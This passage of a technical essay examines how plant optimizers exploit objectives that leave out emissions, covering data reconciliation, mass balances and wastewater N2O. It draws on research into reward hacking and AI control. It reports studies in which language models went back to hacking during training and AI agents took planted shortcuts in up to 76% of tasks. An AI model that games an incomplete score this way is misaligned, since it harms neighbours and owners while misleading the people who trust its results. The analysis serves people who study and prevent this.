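where yᵢ is a meter's reading and σᵢ its standard deviation, the typical size of its random error. This is weighted least squares. It moves uncertain readings a lot and precise ones very little.

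Suppose each meter in the four-stream plant has a standard deviation of 1% of its flow, and the meters read 101.0, 89.6, 6.0 and 4.0. The outputs total 1.4 less than the feed. With a single balance, each reading is adjusted by a share of the gap proportional to its σ². This lowers the feed to 100.23 and raises the product to 90.22, while the waste and vent change by less than 0.01.

The method does improve data. In a simulated network of 32 nodes and 61 streams, Mah, Stanley and Downing cut the total error by 42 to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters. *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* (Özyurt and Pike, 2004) describes such cleaning as necessary before online optimization. A plant may therefore already reconcile its data every time its process optimizer runs, and an exploit can still arise from perfectly reconciled figures.

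### Tests for gross errors

Least squares assumes that errors are small and random. A broken meter or an unknown leak introduces a gross error, which violates that assumption. *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control* (Stanley, 1982) warns that the method spreads such an error over all the estimates, so the largest adjustment is not necessarily to the broken meter's reading.

Engineers therefore use statistical tests. The global test combines all the imbalances into one number and compares it with what random error would produce. The nodal test does this separately for each balance, and the measurement test checks how far reconciliation moved each reading.

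Tamhane and Mah apply all three tests to a unit with two inputs, two outputs and three chemical components. The global test gives 8.46, above the 5% threshold of 7.82, so something is wrong. The measurement test flags the second and third streams. The nodal test detects nothing, because the errors in those two streams nearly cancel in each balance. With only the total mass balance, all four meters would get the same score of 0.625, far too low to raise suspicion. Even a high score could not show which meter was faulty, because all four would share it.

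None of these tests can detect an exploit. The readings are the true flows plus the meters' errors, y = x + e. Because the true flows balance, Ax = 0, and the imbalance is Ay = Ax + Ae = Ae, which depends only on the errors. The optimizer can therefore move any amount from waste to vent without making the tests raise an alarm more often than their false-alarm rate. When some streams have no meter, the software first combines the balances to eliminate those streams, but the true flows still cancel in the balances that remain.

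An exploit leaves a gap only when the lost material takes a route that is missing from A, such as a drain left off the flowsheet. Even then, the cause is ambiguous. In *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade*, Bagajewicz gives the example of a unit whose inlet meter reads 100 and whose outlet meter reads 95. These readings fit a leak of 5, an inlet meter that reads 5 too high, or an outlet meter that reads 5 too low. He calls such sets of errors equivalent because reconciliation gives the same fit for each. They arise when the suspect streams and leaks form a loop through the network, again with the surroundings as a node.

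Larger networks have the same problem with several errors at once. In another of Bagajewicz's examples, one meter reads 2 too low and another reads 1 too high. Two other pairs of errors, each involving a third meter, explain the data equally well. He adds that the commercial software of the time considered only faulty meters, not leaks. An engineer who relied on it could respond to a real loss by switching off a working meter.

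### Small streams disappear in the noise

Calculating a small stream as the difference between two large ones gives an imprecise result. With 1% meters, the standard deviations are 1 tonne an hour for the feed, 0.9 for the product and 0.06 for the waste. The vent flow calculated by difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.9² + 0.06²), or about 1.35 tonnes an hour, a third of its original value.

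Suppose the optimizer moves 1 tonne an hour from waste to vent. The waste meter clearly shows the drop from 6 to 5 tonnes an hour. But the inferred vent flow rises from 4 to 5, give or take 1.35, so the engineer cannot tell where the tonne went. The owner gains €550 an hour if it became product, but the change loses €150 an hour overall if it went up the vent.

A vent meter would settle the question only if it were accurate, and the balance is a weak check on its accuracy. With a single balance and a 5% test, the gap counts as a gross error only if it exceeds about 2.6 tonnes an hour. If the vent carried 6 tonnes an hour and its meter were stuck at 4, the plant would still pass about two checks in three. Spindler calls this the difference between structural and practical redundancy. The formula for replacing a measurement exists, but its result is too uncertain to use. His example is a wastewater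 plant, where dewatered sludge is such a small part of the flow that nobody could calculate its volume from what enters and leaves.

The problem can be much worse in real factories than in the example. The National Academies committee describes a plant that made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Its balance closed to within 1%, which left 50,000 pounds a day unexplained, while monitoring confirmed its estimated emissions of 191 pounds a day. In another case, two facilities closed their balance for methyl compounds to within 1%, but the difference implied impossible emissions of *minus* 189,000 pounds. An estimate from standard emission factors gave about 37,000 pounds.

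Balances are much more reliable when most of the material escapes. EPA's *Introduction* (2024) to its compilation of emission factors recommends them for sulphur in fuel or for solvent in an uncontrolled coating process, but warns against them where the loss is a small part of the throughput.

Averaging can also help. If the hourly errors were independent, averaging a week of readings would cut the vent's standard deviation from 1.35 to about 0.1 tonnes an hour, and comparing one week with the next would expose a shift of 1 tonne an hour. A constant meter error would mostly cancel in that comparison, but a slow drift would not, and Stanley describes both as very common. If the feed meter drifted by 1% between the two weeks, the drift would imitate or hide the whole shift. Longer averaging and good calibration can therefore reduce the noise, but they cannot add prices to A.

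### Would more meters solve it?

Adding meters solves part of the problem. A meter on each of the two vents breaks the cycle and makes a shift between them visible. Measuring composition adds balances, and Tamhane and Mah used these to find an error that did not show up in the total balance.

As with the ammonia drain, though, a meter alone does not change the score. If the owner of the four-stream plant also adds the true price of €200 a tonne to the objective, moving 3 tonnes an hour to the vent lowers the score by €450 an hour, which removes the incentive to do it. More instruments also give people more numbers to watch and, as Stanley notes, make it more likely that at least one measurement has failed.

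### Would the second law of thermodynamics?

A megawatt of heat at 150 °C counts the same in an energy balance as a megawatt at 30 °C. In surroundings at 20 °C, however, an ideal engine could turn about 31% of the hotter heat into work, but only about 3% of the cooler heat. This difference follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a process and its surroundings never falls. A check based on the second law can reject simulated strategies that satisfy every mass and energy balance, such as one in which heat flows unaided from a cold stream to a hot one.

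It cannot reject an exploit, because everything a real plant does obeys the second law.

The optimizer could also be made to minimize the entropy the plant generates, which would penalize wasted pressure and heat. This would be an improvement for the benzene plant, whose agent described throttling as essentially free. But entropy is a poor substitute for the price of harm. If the plant treats waste by burning it, the burning generates a lot of entropy on site, while vented vapour does most of its mixing outside, so a score that counted only entropy generated inside the plant would probably favour venting.

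### What the balances do contribute

Balances limit how large a hidden loss can be. In the four-stream plant, feed minus product is 10 tonnes an hour, so the waste and the vent must total 10. Even if all the waste went up the vent, the shift would be at most 6 tonnes an hour and would cost at most €900 an hour in true value. With meters accurate to 1%, the 10-tonne total is uncertain by about 2.6 tonnes an hour either way, so a cautious owner would allow for a total of nearly 13.

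A limit like this also catches absurd reports. The National Academies committee gives the example of an adhesive maker that buys 30,000 pounds of solvent a year and mistakenly reports the whole mass of its wastewater as solvent. The reported discharge would exceed the amount of solvent the factory had bought.

Balances also show that a stream cannot shrink unless another stream changes. If the optimizer's report lists 3 tonnes an hour less waste, the plant must be taking in less feed, making more product or venting more, and these changes must add up to 3 tonnes an hour. An engineer who finds the feed and product unchanged over several weeks can conclude that the vent has grown, without metering it. The owner can then divide the €150 gain by the 3 tonnes to get a break-even price of €50 a tonne, and ask whether venting a tonne does more than €50 of harm.

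## Why optimization finds what the objective leaves out

Mass and energy balances leave room for exploits, and an optimizer tends to find them because it searches for the changes that raise the score most. Among random balance-preserving changes that raise the four-stream plant's score, only about 9% lower the true value. But once an optimizer has made the easy improvements, the best remaining way to improve a counted quantity is often to use up an uncounted one.

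### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but a machine changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes share a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the attributes and C increases with every one. Once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

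"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four. Because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

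Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, for a true value of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the true value climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero. The true value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. The starting values and the lower limit of zero are illustrative, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall, and they find an eventual loss for every pair of attributes that the proxy might count.

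A short proof shows that the optimizer drives omitted attributes down to their floors. Suppose it has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Although the objective gives that attribute no weight, lowering it slightly would loosen the constraint, and the optimizer could use the slack to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the score, so the state cannot be final.

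Running out of an attribute is not always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it becomes one under two conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given true value is compact, whatever value one picks.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, regardless of the algorithm. The compactness condition usually reflects diminishing returns. The paper defines an attribute's "sensitivity" as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), where U is the true value. This is roughly the true value gained by using a unit of the shared resource on attribute i. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then, with some technical assumptions, the condition holds.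 Early trades may be worthwhile, but later ones sacrifice scarce attributes to increase those that are already plentiful.

### A mass balance as the shared constraint

In the four-stream plant, if the feed and product stay the same, the treated waste and the vent must total 10 tonnes an hour. The owner and the neighbours would like less of both, but reducing one increases the other, the same trade-off as between the attributes in the model. Because the score deducts for treatment but not for venting, the optimizer will send all 10 tonnes to the vent if the equipment allows it. This raises the score by €300 an hour and lowers the true value by €900 an hour.

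With constant prices, though, the result depends on which quantity the objective omits. If the objective charged the true €200 for each vented tonne and nothing for treatment, the optimizer would move the 4 vented tonnes into the waste. That would prevent €800 of harm an hour and cost €200 in treatment, so the true value would rise by €600 even though the objective was just as incomplete. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because constant prices have no diminishing returns and fail its compactness condition.

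Harm often grows faster than the flow that causes it. Suppose that venting v tonnes an hour does €5v² of harm instead of €200 a tonne:

| Vent (t/h) | Gain in score (€/h) | Extra harm (€/h) | Change in true value (€/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 200 | 240 | −40 |
| 10 | 300 | 420 | −120 |

The first tonne is a small but real improvement, so a trial that stopped there would give the owner good reason to trust the objective. Skalse and colleagues warn about this pattern in machine learning, where simple behaviour early in training can make a proxy look reliable before further optimization lowers the true reward.

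Some aims are compatible under a mass balance. The product, waste and vent must total 100, so a tonne recovered from the vent can become product, which benefits both the owner and the neighbours. Conflict usually arises over the steam, cooling or equipment time that recovery needs. In a real plant, the shared constraint is therefore the balances together with limited energy and capacity.

### The same problem with paid workers

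Economists reached a similar conclusion about people decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers and contractors whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity or teach writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may do lower-quality work or, if someone checks for that, wear out the shared machines.

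In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus on measured output. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker doesn't mind risk and puts some effort into both, the best bonus for a unit of the first task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first.

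Suppose an extra unit of output is worth €10, a unit of machine care is worth €8, and each extra unit of output displaces half a unit of care. The best bonus is then €6 rather than €10. If a unit of care is worth more than €20, the formula gives a negative bonus, so rewarding output does more harm than good. If effort on one task instead makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus rises.

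Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home-remodelling job that is worthless unless the contractor works carefully, which nobody can measure. In their model, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even though the customer can easily check when the work is finished.

The problem could be worse with software than with a worker. The model assumes that people on a fixed wage still do some work willingly, so a worker with no bonus for machine care may still oil the machine. A process optimizer has no such willingness, so if the score gives no weight to a catalyst's condition, the optimizer protects the catalyst only by accident.

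A plant owner has an advantage over an employer, who has to guess what a worker cares about. The owner can usually read the optimizer's objective and list the quantities it omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the multitask result to AI, describes the structure of an AI system's performance measure as "uniquely transparent".

### Why safe proxies are rare

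Skalse and colleagues ask which proxies could never mislead an optimizer. As the previous section mentioned, they call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises one and lowers the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards.

Unhackable proxies are rare because an optimizer can turn ties in the score into wrong rankings. Suppose recipes A and B both score €1,000 an hour, but A has a true value of €900 and B only €400. Recipe C scores €1,200 and has a true value of €800. If the plant runs B 95% of the time and C the other 5%, it scores €1,010 an hour and has a true value of €420. This mixture scores higher than A, even though A is worth more than twice as much.

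A plant that can mix recipes freely has endless ways to reach the same score, because a mixture of a high-scoring and a low-scoring recipe can match any score in between. The score is safe only if recipes that tie on it also have the same true value. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) bases a hypothesis on a similar observation. An evaluator compresses many features into one number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score, and optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce.

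Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when the choice is limited to policies within any small margin of the best score. If the choice is instead limited to a finite set of policies that differ enough, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the wording of that condition. It also proves a similar impossibility result for optimizers that rely on an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies. A fixed set of recipes may therefore protect a plant less if a learned model predicts what each recipe will do.

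Even when there are only a few options, whether a proxy is safe can depend on their exact values. In another version of the cleaning-robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that counts each room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3).

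Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if an optimizer would never find that pair.

### What happened in experiments

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on that question. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of highway traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and a diabetes patient, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

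The results differed by the kind of flaw:

| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Speed counted only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few for firm conclusions, but in these experiments a wrong weight did less damage than a missing or substituted quantity.

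The closest parallel to an unpriced quantity in a plant is the political cost that the COVID proxy ignored, an omission Pan and colleagues class as ontological. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it did well on everything the proxy counted. But it imposed the rules when the public could see little sign of infection, which might have provoked unrest.

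The traffic policy that stopped cars from joining the highway appeared only with larger neural networks, while smaller ones let the cars merge. Pan and colleagues call such sudden shifts "phase transitions" and warn that extrapolating from weaker policies would miss them. An optimizer that has behaved well for years could likewise change its strategy after a software upgrade.

Changes other than larger networks also lowered the true reward. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered it while leaving the proxy roughly constant. More virus testing, which gave the policy better information, tended to lower it slightly. For an Atari proxy listed among the four harmless cases, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. A more precise valve or a better analyser might have similar effects in a plant, although nobody tested that here.

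The result of the diabetes experiment also depends on whose values define the true reward. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger policy lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, so it counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in a similar simulator, where the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin.

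### Proxies that worked until someone optimized them

Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in cases where optimizing them did harm. The definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares an optimized policy with a base policy, fits this pattern. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward under the base policy, r, is above zero. In symbols, a policy π optimized for such a proxy is hacking if its expected true reward, J(π, R), is below that of the base policy:

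J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In the four-stream plant, the treatment bill could easily be a correlated proxy for the harm. Suppose the plant sends 5 tonnes an hour to treatment and 3 up the vent on good days, and 7 and 5 on bad days. In those records, a low treatment bill goes with little venting, so it seems a fair guide to the harm. The optimizer then lowers the vessel pressure, which the operators rarely did, and the plant produces 3 tonnes an hour of waste and 7 of vapour. The records contain nothing like that combination, so the old correlation can't be used to predict venting under the new conditions.

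In all five simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. Units differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Simulation | Base policy | Optimized for proxy | Optimized for true reward |
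|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The losses were usually much larger than the possible gains. In the traffic simulation, optimizing a perfect objective would have raised the true reward by 1.35 thousand, while optimizing the proxy lowered it by 55 thousand. The five simulations were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results show how severe it can be but don't measure how common it is.

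*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the correlation-based definition of a hackable proxy is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable under the correlation-based definition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that watching for a fall in true performance can miss exploits that are present from the start. It also distinguishes the worst exploit that exists from the one a search finds, which depends on the search method and its budget.

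*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies when language models in training turn to hacking. The models solved problems honestly for a while, and some then went back to hacking. They went back sooner when the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning at each step. With easier problems, one of two models never went back. If process optimizers behave similarly, the risk of gaming would be greatest at a well-run plant, where few honest gains remain.

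*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often AI agents take shortcuts that researchers planted in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Only two of the seven agents stayed at or below 50%. Prompting the agents to keep their results valid lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and one model cheated more often with the prompt. These agents were writing machine-learning code, so the percentages don't carry over to chemical plants, but they do show that agents often use an available exploit.

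### When the argument fails in a plant

The tendency the theory predicts depends on assumptions that a real plant may not meet. Many plants start with some slack, such as a badly tuned controller or a dirty heat exchanger. The optimizer can then improve the score for a while without worsening anything the objective omits.

Hard limits also reduce the harm. If the vent pipe can carry only 5 tonnes an hour, the optimizer can move just 1 tonne, and at €200 of harm a tonne the loss is €150 an hour instead of €900. In the version where harm grows with the square of the flow, the same limit leaves the true value €5 higher. But the proof about omitted attributes also implies that the optimizer will tend to run at the limit, as all three methods did with the benzene plant's drum temperature, so a limit set as a rare extreme may become the normal operating point.

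Limiting an optimizer to small moves is safe only under some conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough move raises the true value if the proxy counts the attributes to which the true value is most sensitive at that moment. The optimizer must also be efficient, which means it never reduces an omitted attribute without using the freed resource for a counted one. The original four-stream plant fails the sensitivity condition because a vented tonne does €200 of harm, while treating it costs €50. Even shifting 0.1 tonnes an hour from treatment to the vent loses €15 an hour. If harm instead grows with the square of the vented flow, the next vented tonne initially does about €40 of harm, so small moves help until the vent reaches 5 tonnes an hour.

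The proposed remedy is therefore to let the optimizer change the plant a little, then review which attributes matter most and update the proxy. The optimizer must change the plant slowly enough for the reviews to keep up. Without the assumption of efficiency, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the optimizer off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest holding every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. If the four-stream plant must keep its vent at 4 tonnes an hour, the optimizer can reduce waste only by making more product or using less feed. Turning a tonne of waste into product raises both the score and the true value by €550. In their model, combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state. In practice, someone has to know which attributes the objective omits and be able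 to hold them constant. Other remedies, such as keeping the optimizer close to past operation or flagging unusual policies, require less such knowledge.

Finally, an omitted quantity may improve along with the score. In one Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so the true game score also rose. In the four-stream plant, turning a tonne of vented material into product raises the score by €500 and the true value by €700.

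This agreement may hold over only part of the operating range. A boiler that burns its fuel with less excess air wastes less heat, so it needs less fuel and emits less carbon dioxide. But if the optimizer cuts the air too far, some of the fuel burns incompletely and the boiler starts to emit carbon monoxide.

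## Losses moved into unmeasured streams

If the stack of an air-starved boiler has no carbon monoxide analyser, neither the operators nor the optimizer will detect the escaping gas.

Suppose a plant distils used solvent to recover it. Of every 100 kilograms that enter, 5 stay behind in a residue, which the plant weighs and pays a contractor to burn, and 1 escapes as vapour through a vent. The vent has no meter, so the plant's software always assumes a vent loss of 1 kilogram, based on an old test. It subtracts both losses from the input to calculate a recovery of 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 kilograms, or 94%.

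The optimizer finds that running the still hotter leaves only 2 kilograms in the residue. The condenser cannot catch the extra vapour, so 4 kilograms now go up the vent. The plant recovers 94 kilograms, as before, but the software assumes a vent loss of 1 kilogram and reports 100 − 2 − 1 = 97%. The disposal bill also falls because there is less residue.

A meter on the recovered solvent would expose the error, because the outflows would add up to 94 + 2 + 1 = 97 kilograms, 3 less than the feed. The outdated constant causes this gap, since the actual flows balance. The software could also use the meter reading to calculate the vent flow by difference, which would give the correct 4 kilograms. Neither remedy works when the lost material leaves through two unmeasured streams, as nitrogen does in a sewage works.

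### How cutting the air can produce nitrous oxide

Sewage works use bacteria to remove nitrogen. In tanks aerated by blowers, one group of bacteria oxidizes ammonia to nitrite and another oxidizes nitrite to nitrate. In tanks without air, other bacteria convert the nitrate to nitrite, then nitric oxide, then nitrous oxide (N2O) and finally nitrogen gas (N2). N2 is harmless and makes up most of the atmosphere. A kilogram of N2O warms the climate about 273 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century.

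The blowers use a lot of metered electricity, so an optimizer can reduce measured energy use by lowering the dissolved oxygen setpoint. Low oxygen slows the bacteria that oxidize nitrite more than those that oxidize ammonia, so nitrite builds up. The ammonia oxidizers can then use nitrite in place of oxygen and turn it into N2O. They also release N2O when they oxidize ammonia incompletely, and the bacteria in the unaerated tanks release it when they stop one step short of producing N2. *Nitrification kinetics, N2O emission, and energy use in intermittently aerated hybrid reactor* describes all three routes and names low oxygen and the aeration pattern as major influences.

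Measurements support the role of nitrite. In *Successful year-round mainstream partial nitritation anammox*, a study of a process that makes nitrite on purpose, N2O emissions rose with the nitrite concentration. But the main route to N2O differs from plant to plant. Tumendelger, Alshboul and Lorke (2019), in *Methane and nitrous oxide emission from different treatment units*, analysed gas from two treatment plants in southwest Germany. At one plant, incomplete ammonia oxidation produced 86–96% of the N2O in the aerated tank, while at the other the main source was ammonia oxidizers converting nitrite. A setting that is safe at one plant may therefore be a poor choice at another.

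A sewage works normally measures the nitrogen in the incoming sewage and the treated water, and it can sample the sludge. Any nitrogen not accounted for there must have left as gas, either N2 or N2O. Usually neither gas is metered, so the two streams form a cycle through the surroundings, and the balance can determine at most their total. Even that total is rough. Spindler points out that sewage works rarely use data reconciliation, partly because the inflow never settles to a steady state and the size of the measurement errors is not well known.

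Many works do report an N2O figure. According to Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, most have relied on generic emission factors, usually by multiplying the incoming nitrogen by a fixed percentage, which is a constant like the one at the solvent plant. If the factor is 1%, a works that receives 1,000 kilograms of nitrogen a day reports 10 kilograms leaving as N2O, however the optimizer runs the blowers. Even the correct carbon price on that figure would give the optimizer no reason to limit N2O.

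### How much N2O cancels an energy saving

Sewage works contribute to warming directly, through N2O and methane, and indirectly, through the energy they use, as UNEP-DHI's *Climate Mitigation in Wastewater Treatment* (2025) sets out. The two can be put in the same unit. If generating a kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, 1 kilogram of N2O cancels the carbon saving of

273 / 0.4 ≈ 680 kWh.

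One kilogram of N2O has the same warming effect as the CO2 from about 290 kWh of electricity on a coal-fired grid that emits 0.94 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. On a clean grid that emits 0.1 kilograms, the equivalent is 2,730 kWh, so N2O matters more relative to electricity use as the grid gets cleaner.

The quantities are small compared with the nitrogen passing through the plant. In *Minimising Overall Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Wastewater Treatment Plants*, Corominas, Flores-Alsina and colleagues simulated a standard treatment plant that receives 1,150 kilograms of nitrogen a day. Replacing fixed aeration with two simple controllers, one for dissolved oxygen and one for nitrate, cut aeration energy from 5,626 to 4,790 kWh a day.

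N2O fell too, from 16 to 10 kilograms a day, because the oxygen controller prevented nitrite from building up. At the exchange rate above, the drop in N2O benefited the climate about five times as much as the electricity savings did. Using less air is therefore often a real improvement, and an owner who looked only at the electricity bill would have undervalued this change.

But the same saving of 836 kWh a day would have brought no carbon benefit if N2O emissions had risen by 1.2 kilograms a day. That much N2O contains 0.8 kilograms of nitrogen, or 0.07% of the nitrogen entering the works, and no nitrogen balance on a real sewage works is precise enough to detect it.

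### Where the simulations agree and disagree

Corominas and colleagues also changed the oxygen setpoint from its default of 2 grams per cubic metre. A higher effluent index in their results means dirtier water.

| | Fixed aeration | Oxygen at 1 | Oxygen at 2 | Oxygen at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost index | 14,107 | 12,318 | 13,254 | 13,990 |
| Effluent index (kg pollution/day) | 6,461 | 7,517 | 6,181 | 5,903 |
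| Greenhouse gases (kg CO2e/m³) | 0.975 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.910 |

Lowering the oxygen from 2 to 1 cuts the cost index by 7%. Extra N2O almost exactly cancels the climate benefit of using less electricity. The water also gets 22% dirtier by the effluent quality index. That loss is visible because treatment works have to measure their effluent, and a discharge limit or a pollution charge could rule the change out. An optimizer could still lower the oxygen until the effluent reached the limit.

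Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues (2014) found a worse result in a later study of much the same simulated works, *Balancing effluent quality, economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions*. They used BSM2G, a version of the benchmark that tracks greenhouse gases. Lowering the setpoint from 2 to 1 again reduced energy use, cost and the carbon dioxide from power generation, but total greenhouse gas emissions rose. They warn against optimizing the energy use of one part of a works alone.

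The difference probably comes from which N2O pathways each model includes. In the earlier model, N2O formed only during the conversion of nitrate to N2. The later model added the conversion of nitrite to N2O by ammonia oxidizers, a pathway that low oxygen encourages. It still left out incomplete ammonia oxidation, the dominant source in the aerated tank of one of the German works. Flores-Alsina and colleagues say that the N2O models were still under development and that their results reflect the models' assumptions.

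They also checked whether the outcome depended on their coal-heavy electricity figure. Switching to average European or American power changed the emissions from the plant's net power use by up to 50%, but changed the total by less than 5%.

In *The trade-off between N2O emission and energy saving through aeration control*, Abulimiti, Wang and colleagues (2022) calibrated a model with a year of hourly water-quality data from a full-scale wastewater works. The best oxygen range depended on the electricity supply. With the current energy mix, keeping oxygen between 0.2 and 1 milligrams per litre gave the lowest total emissions. With the cleaner power they expect by 2050, that range would produce 3.6–4.2% more emissions than a range of 1 to 2. The lower range could therefore be a real gain today but an exploit in 2050, if the works' objective still left out N2O.

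In these studies, researchers chose the setpoints to compare, and no AI found such a trade. The results show that an optimizer rewarded only for saving electricity could find one.

### Do newer controllers count N2O?

The benchmark for wastewater treatment control strategies has had a greenhouse-gas score since 2011, when *Including greenhouse gas emissions during benchmarking of wastewater treatment plant control strategies* (Flores, Corrominas and colleagues) added one to its measures of effluent quality, cost and time in violation. In simulation, control aimed at N2O can work well. *Control strategies for nitrous oxide emissions reduction on wastewater treatment plants operation* (2017) reports emissions about 30% lower than under the default strategy, with a satisfactory balance between water quality and cost.

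Other projects have narrower goals. *Intelligent Control of Wastewater Treatment using Model Predictive Control & Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tests its controller on a detailed simulation of a treatment plant in dry, rainy and stormy weather. Its stated aims are to reduce energy use and cost and to improve the effluent, but not to limit N2O. A learning controller with only those aims would not be penalized for the N2O produced at a low-oxygen setting, though that doesn't mean this one used such a setting.

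*Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) shows how readily a controller exploits a looser limit. The controller sets the air supply and the dose of added carbon in five tanks, and it must keep net energy costs at or below zero. When the water-quality target moved from a strict class to a looser one, the controller cut the air to all five tanks below their normal values. The study presents these "ever-cheaper control strategies" as a benefit of relaxing the limits. A plant that adopted them would need to know how its N2O emissions changed before counting the saving as a climate gain.

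At the Beaurade works in Rennes, France, sensors in the aeration lanes continuously measure dissolved N2O and feed a predictive model, and an AI platform in live operation issues new aeration setpoints every minute. The operator can choose an economic mode or an environmental mode. Isle Utilities, which ran the trial programme and has an interest in its success, reports electricity savings of about 20% and nearly 25,000 tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide equivalent.

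At 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, avoiding that much through electricity savings alone would require a cut of more than 60 million kWh. Most of the claimed benefit must therefore come from N2O, but the article doesn't give a separate N2O figure or the period the savings cover. The economic mode is also worth checking separately, because it may give the N2O reading no weight.

A stronger design compares two identical units side by side. Over several years, the Panheel wastewater works in the Netherlands ran one reactor on standard settings and its twin on new control strategies. Haskoning's *Smart process control halves nitrous oxide emissions at Panheel WWTP* gives the result in its title. This is the vendor's account, but the comparison at least separates the effect of the settings from the effects of the weather and the sewage.

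### Unburned carbon and boiler efficiency

Engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency by starting at 100% and subtracting each heat loss. Hot flue gas carries away the most heat, and reducing excess air reduces that loss. But when a coal boiler gets too little air, more carbon stays unburned in the ash. If the calculation uses a fixed value for the carbon in the ash, it credits the optimizer with the smaller flue-gas loss but leaves out the extra unburned carbon.

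Take coal that contains 20% ash and releases 24 megajoules of heat per kilogram. Carbon releases about 33. If a share c of the ash leaving the boiler is carbon, the fraction of the coal's heat lost this way is

0.20 × c / (1 − c) × 33 / 24.

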